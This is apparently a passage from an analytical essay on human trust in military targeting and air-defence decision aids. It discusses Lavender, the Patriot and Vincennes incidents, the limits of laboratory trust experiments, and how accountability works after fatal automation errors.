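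The Carnegie Endowment essay distinguishes between how these systems affect people's responses to recommendations and how they affect the number of targets a force can find and attack. Experiments on trust address only the first. If 2 percent of approved strikes were mistakes, a force that approved 30 strikes a day would make a mistake about every other day. If it approved 340 a day, it would make almost seven mistakes a day, even if its operators' trust were as well calibrated as before.

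Reports from Gaza show how hard it is to infer trust from speed. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader under Schneier's post, mentions reports that many Israeli operators approved suggestions from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds because they had come to trust it so much. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a quick approval might reflect a commander's policy more than the operator's trust in the software.

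### What simulations leave out

Fear is the most obvious thing missing from the experiments, and it may not simply make operators more careful. Participants with money at stake checked an aid more when a mistake would cost more. But the Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, and the Vincennes was already under threat from boats. Waiting to check feels dangerous, and sometimes is, when the operator seems to be the target. Operators may therefore check more when others are in danger but less when they themselves are. No experiment described here has compared the two situations.

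Rare errors are hard to study in a laboratory session. If an aid makes one serious mistake in 20,000 cases, a session of 200 trials has about a 1 percent chance of including one. Experimenters therefore usually make aids wrong in 10 to 50 percent of cases to get enough errors to analyse. Operators relax more when errors are rare, so these experiments probably understate how often a crew would accept a single wrong alert in a quiet month. Units could study this by occasionally inserting a false track into routine simulator training over a year and recording who questioned it.

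Orders can determine whether operators rely on an aid, whatever their trust ratings. The Patriot crew, for example, had training and rules on when to fire. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, and they suggest testing this with teams. An experiment with a commander, a written procedure and several operators might show that changing one sentence in the procedure affects reliance more than redesigning the display.

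Accountability also works differently after a real mistake. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs likewise found no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes. Both judgements may be fair to people who had minutes or less to decide. Still, other crews can learn from them that following the system and the rules is defensible even when it kills the wrong people. A crew that overruled the symbol on its screen and lost the battery to a real missile would find its decision much harder to justify.
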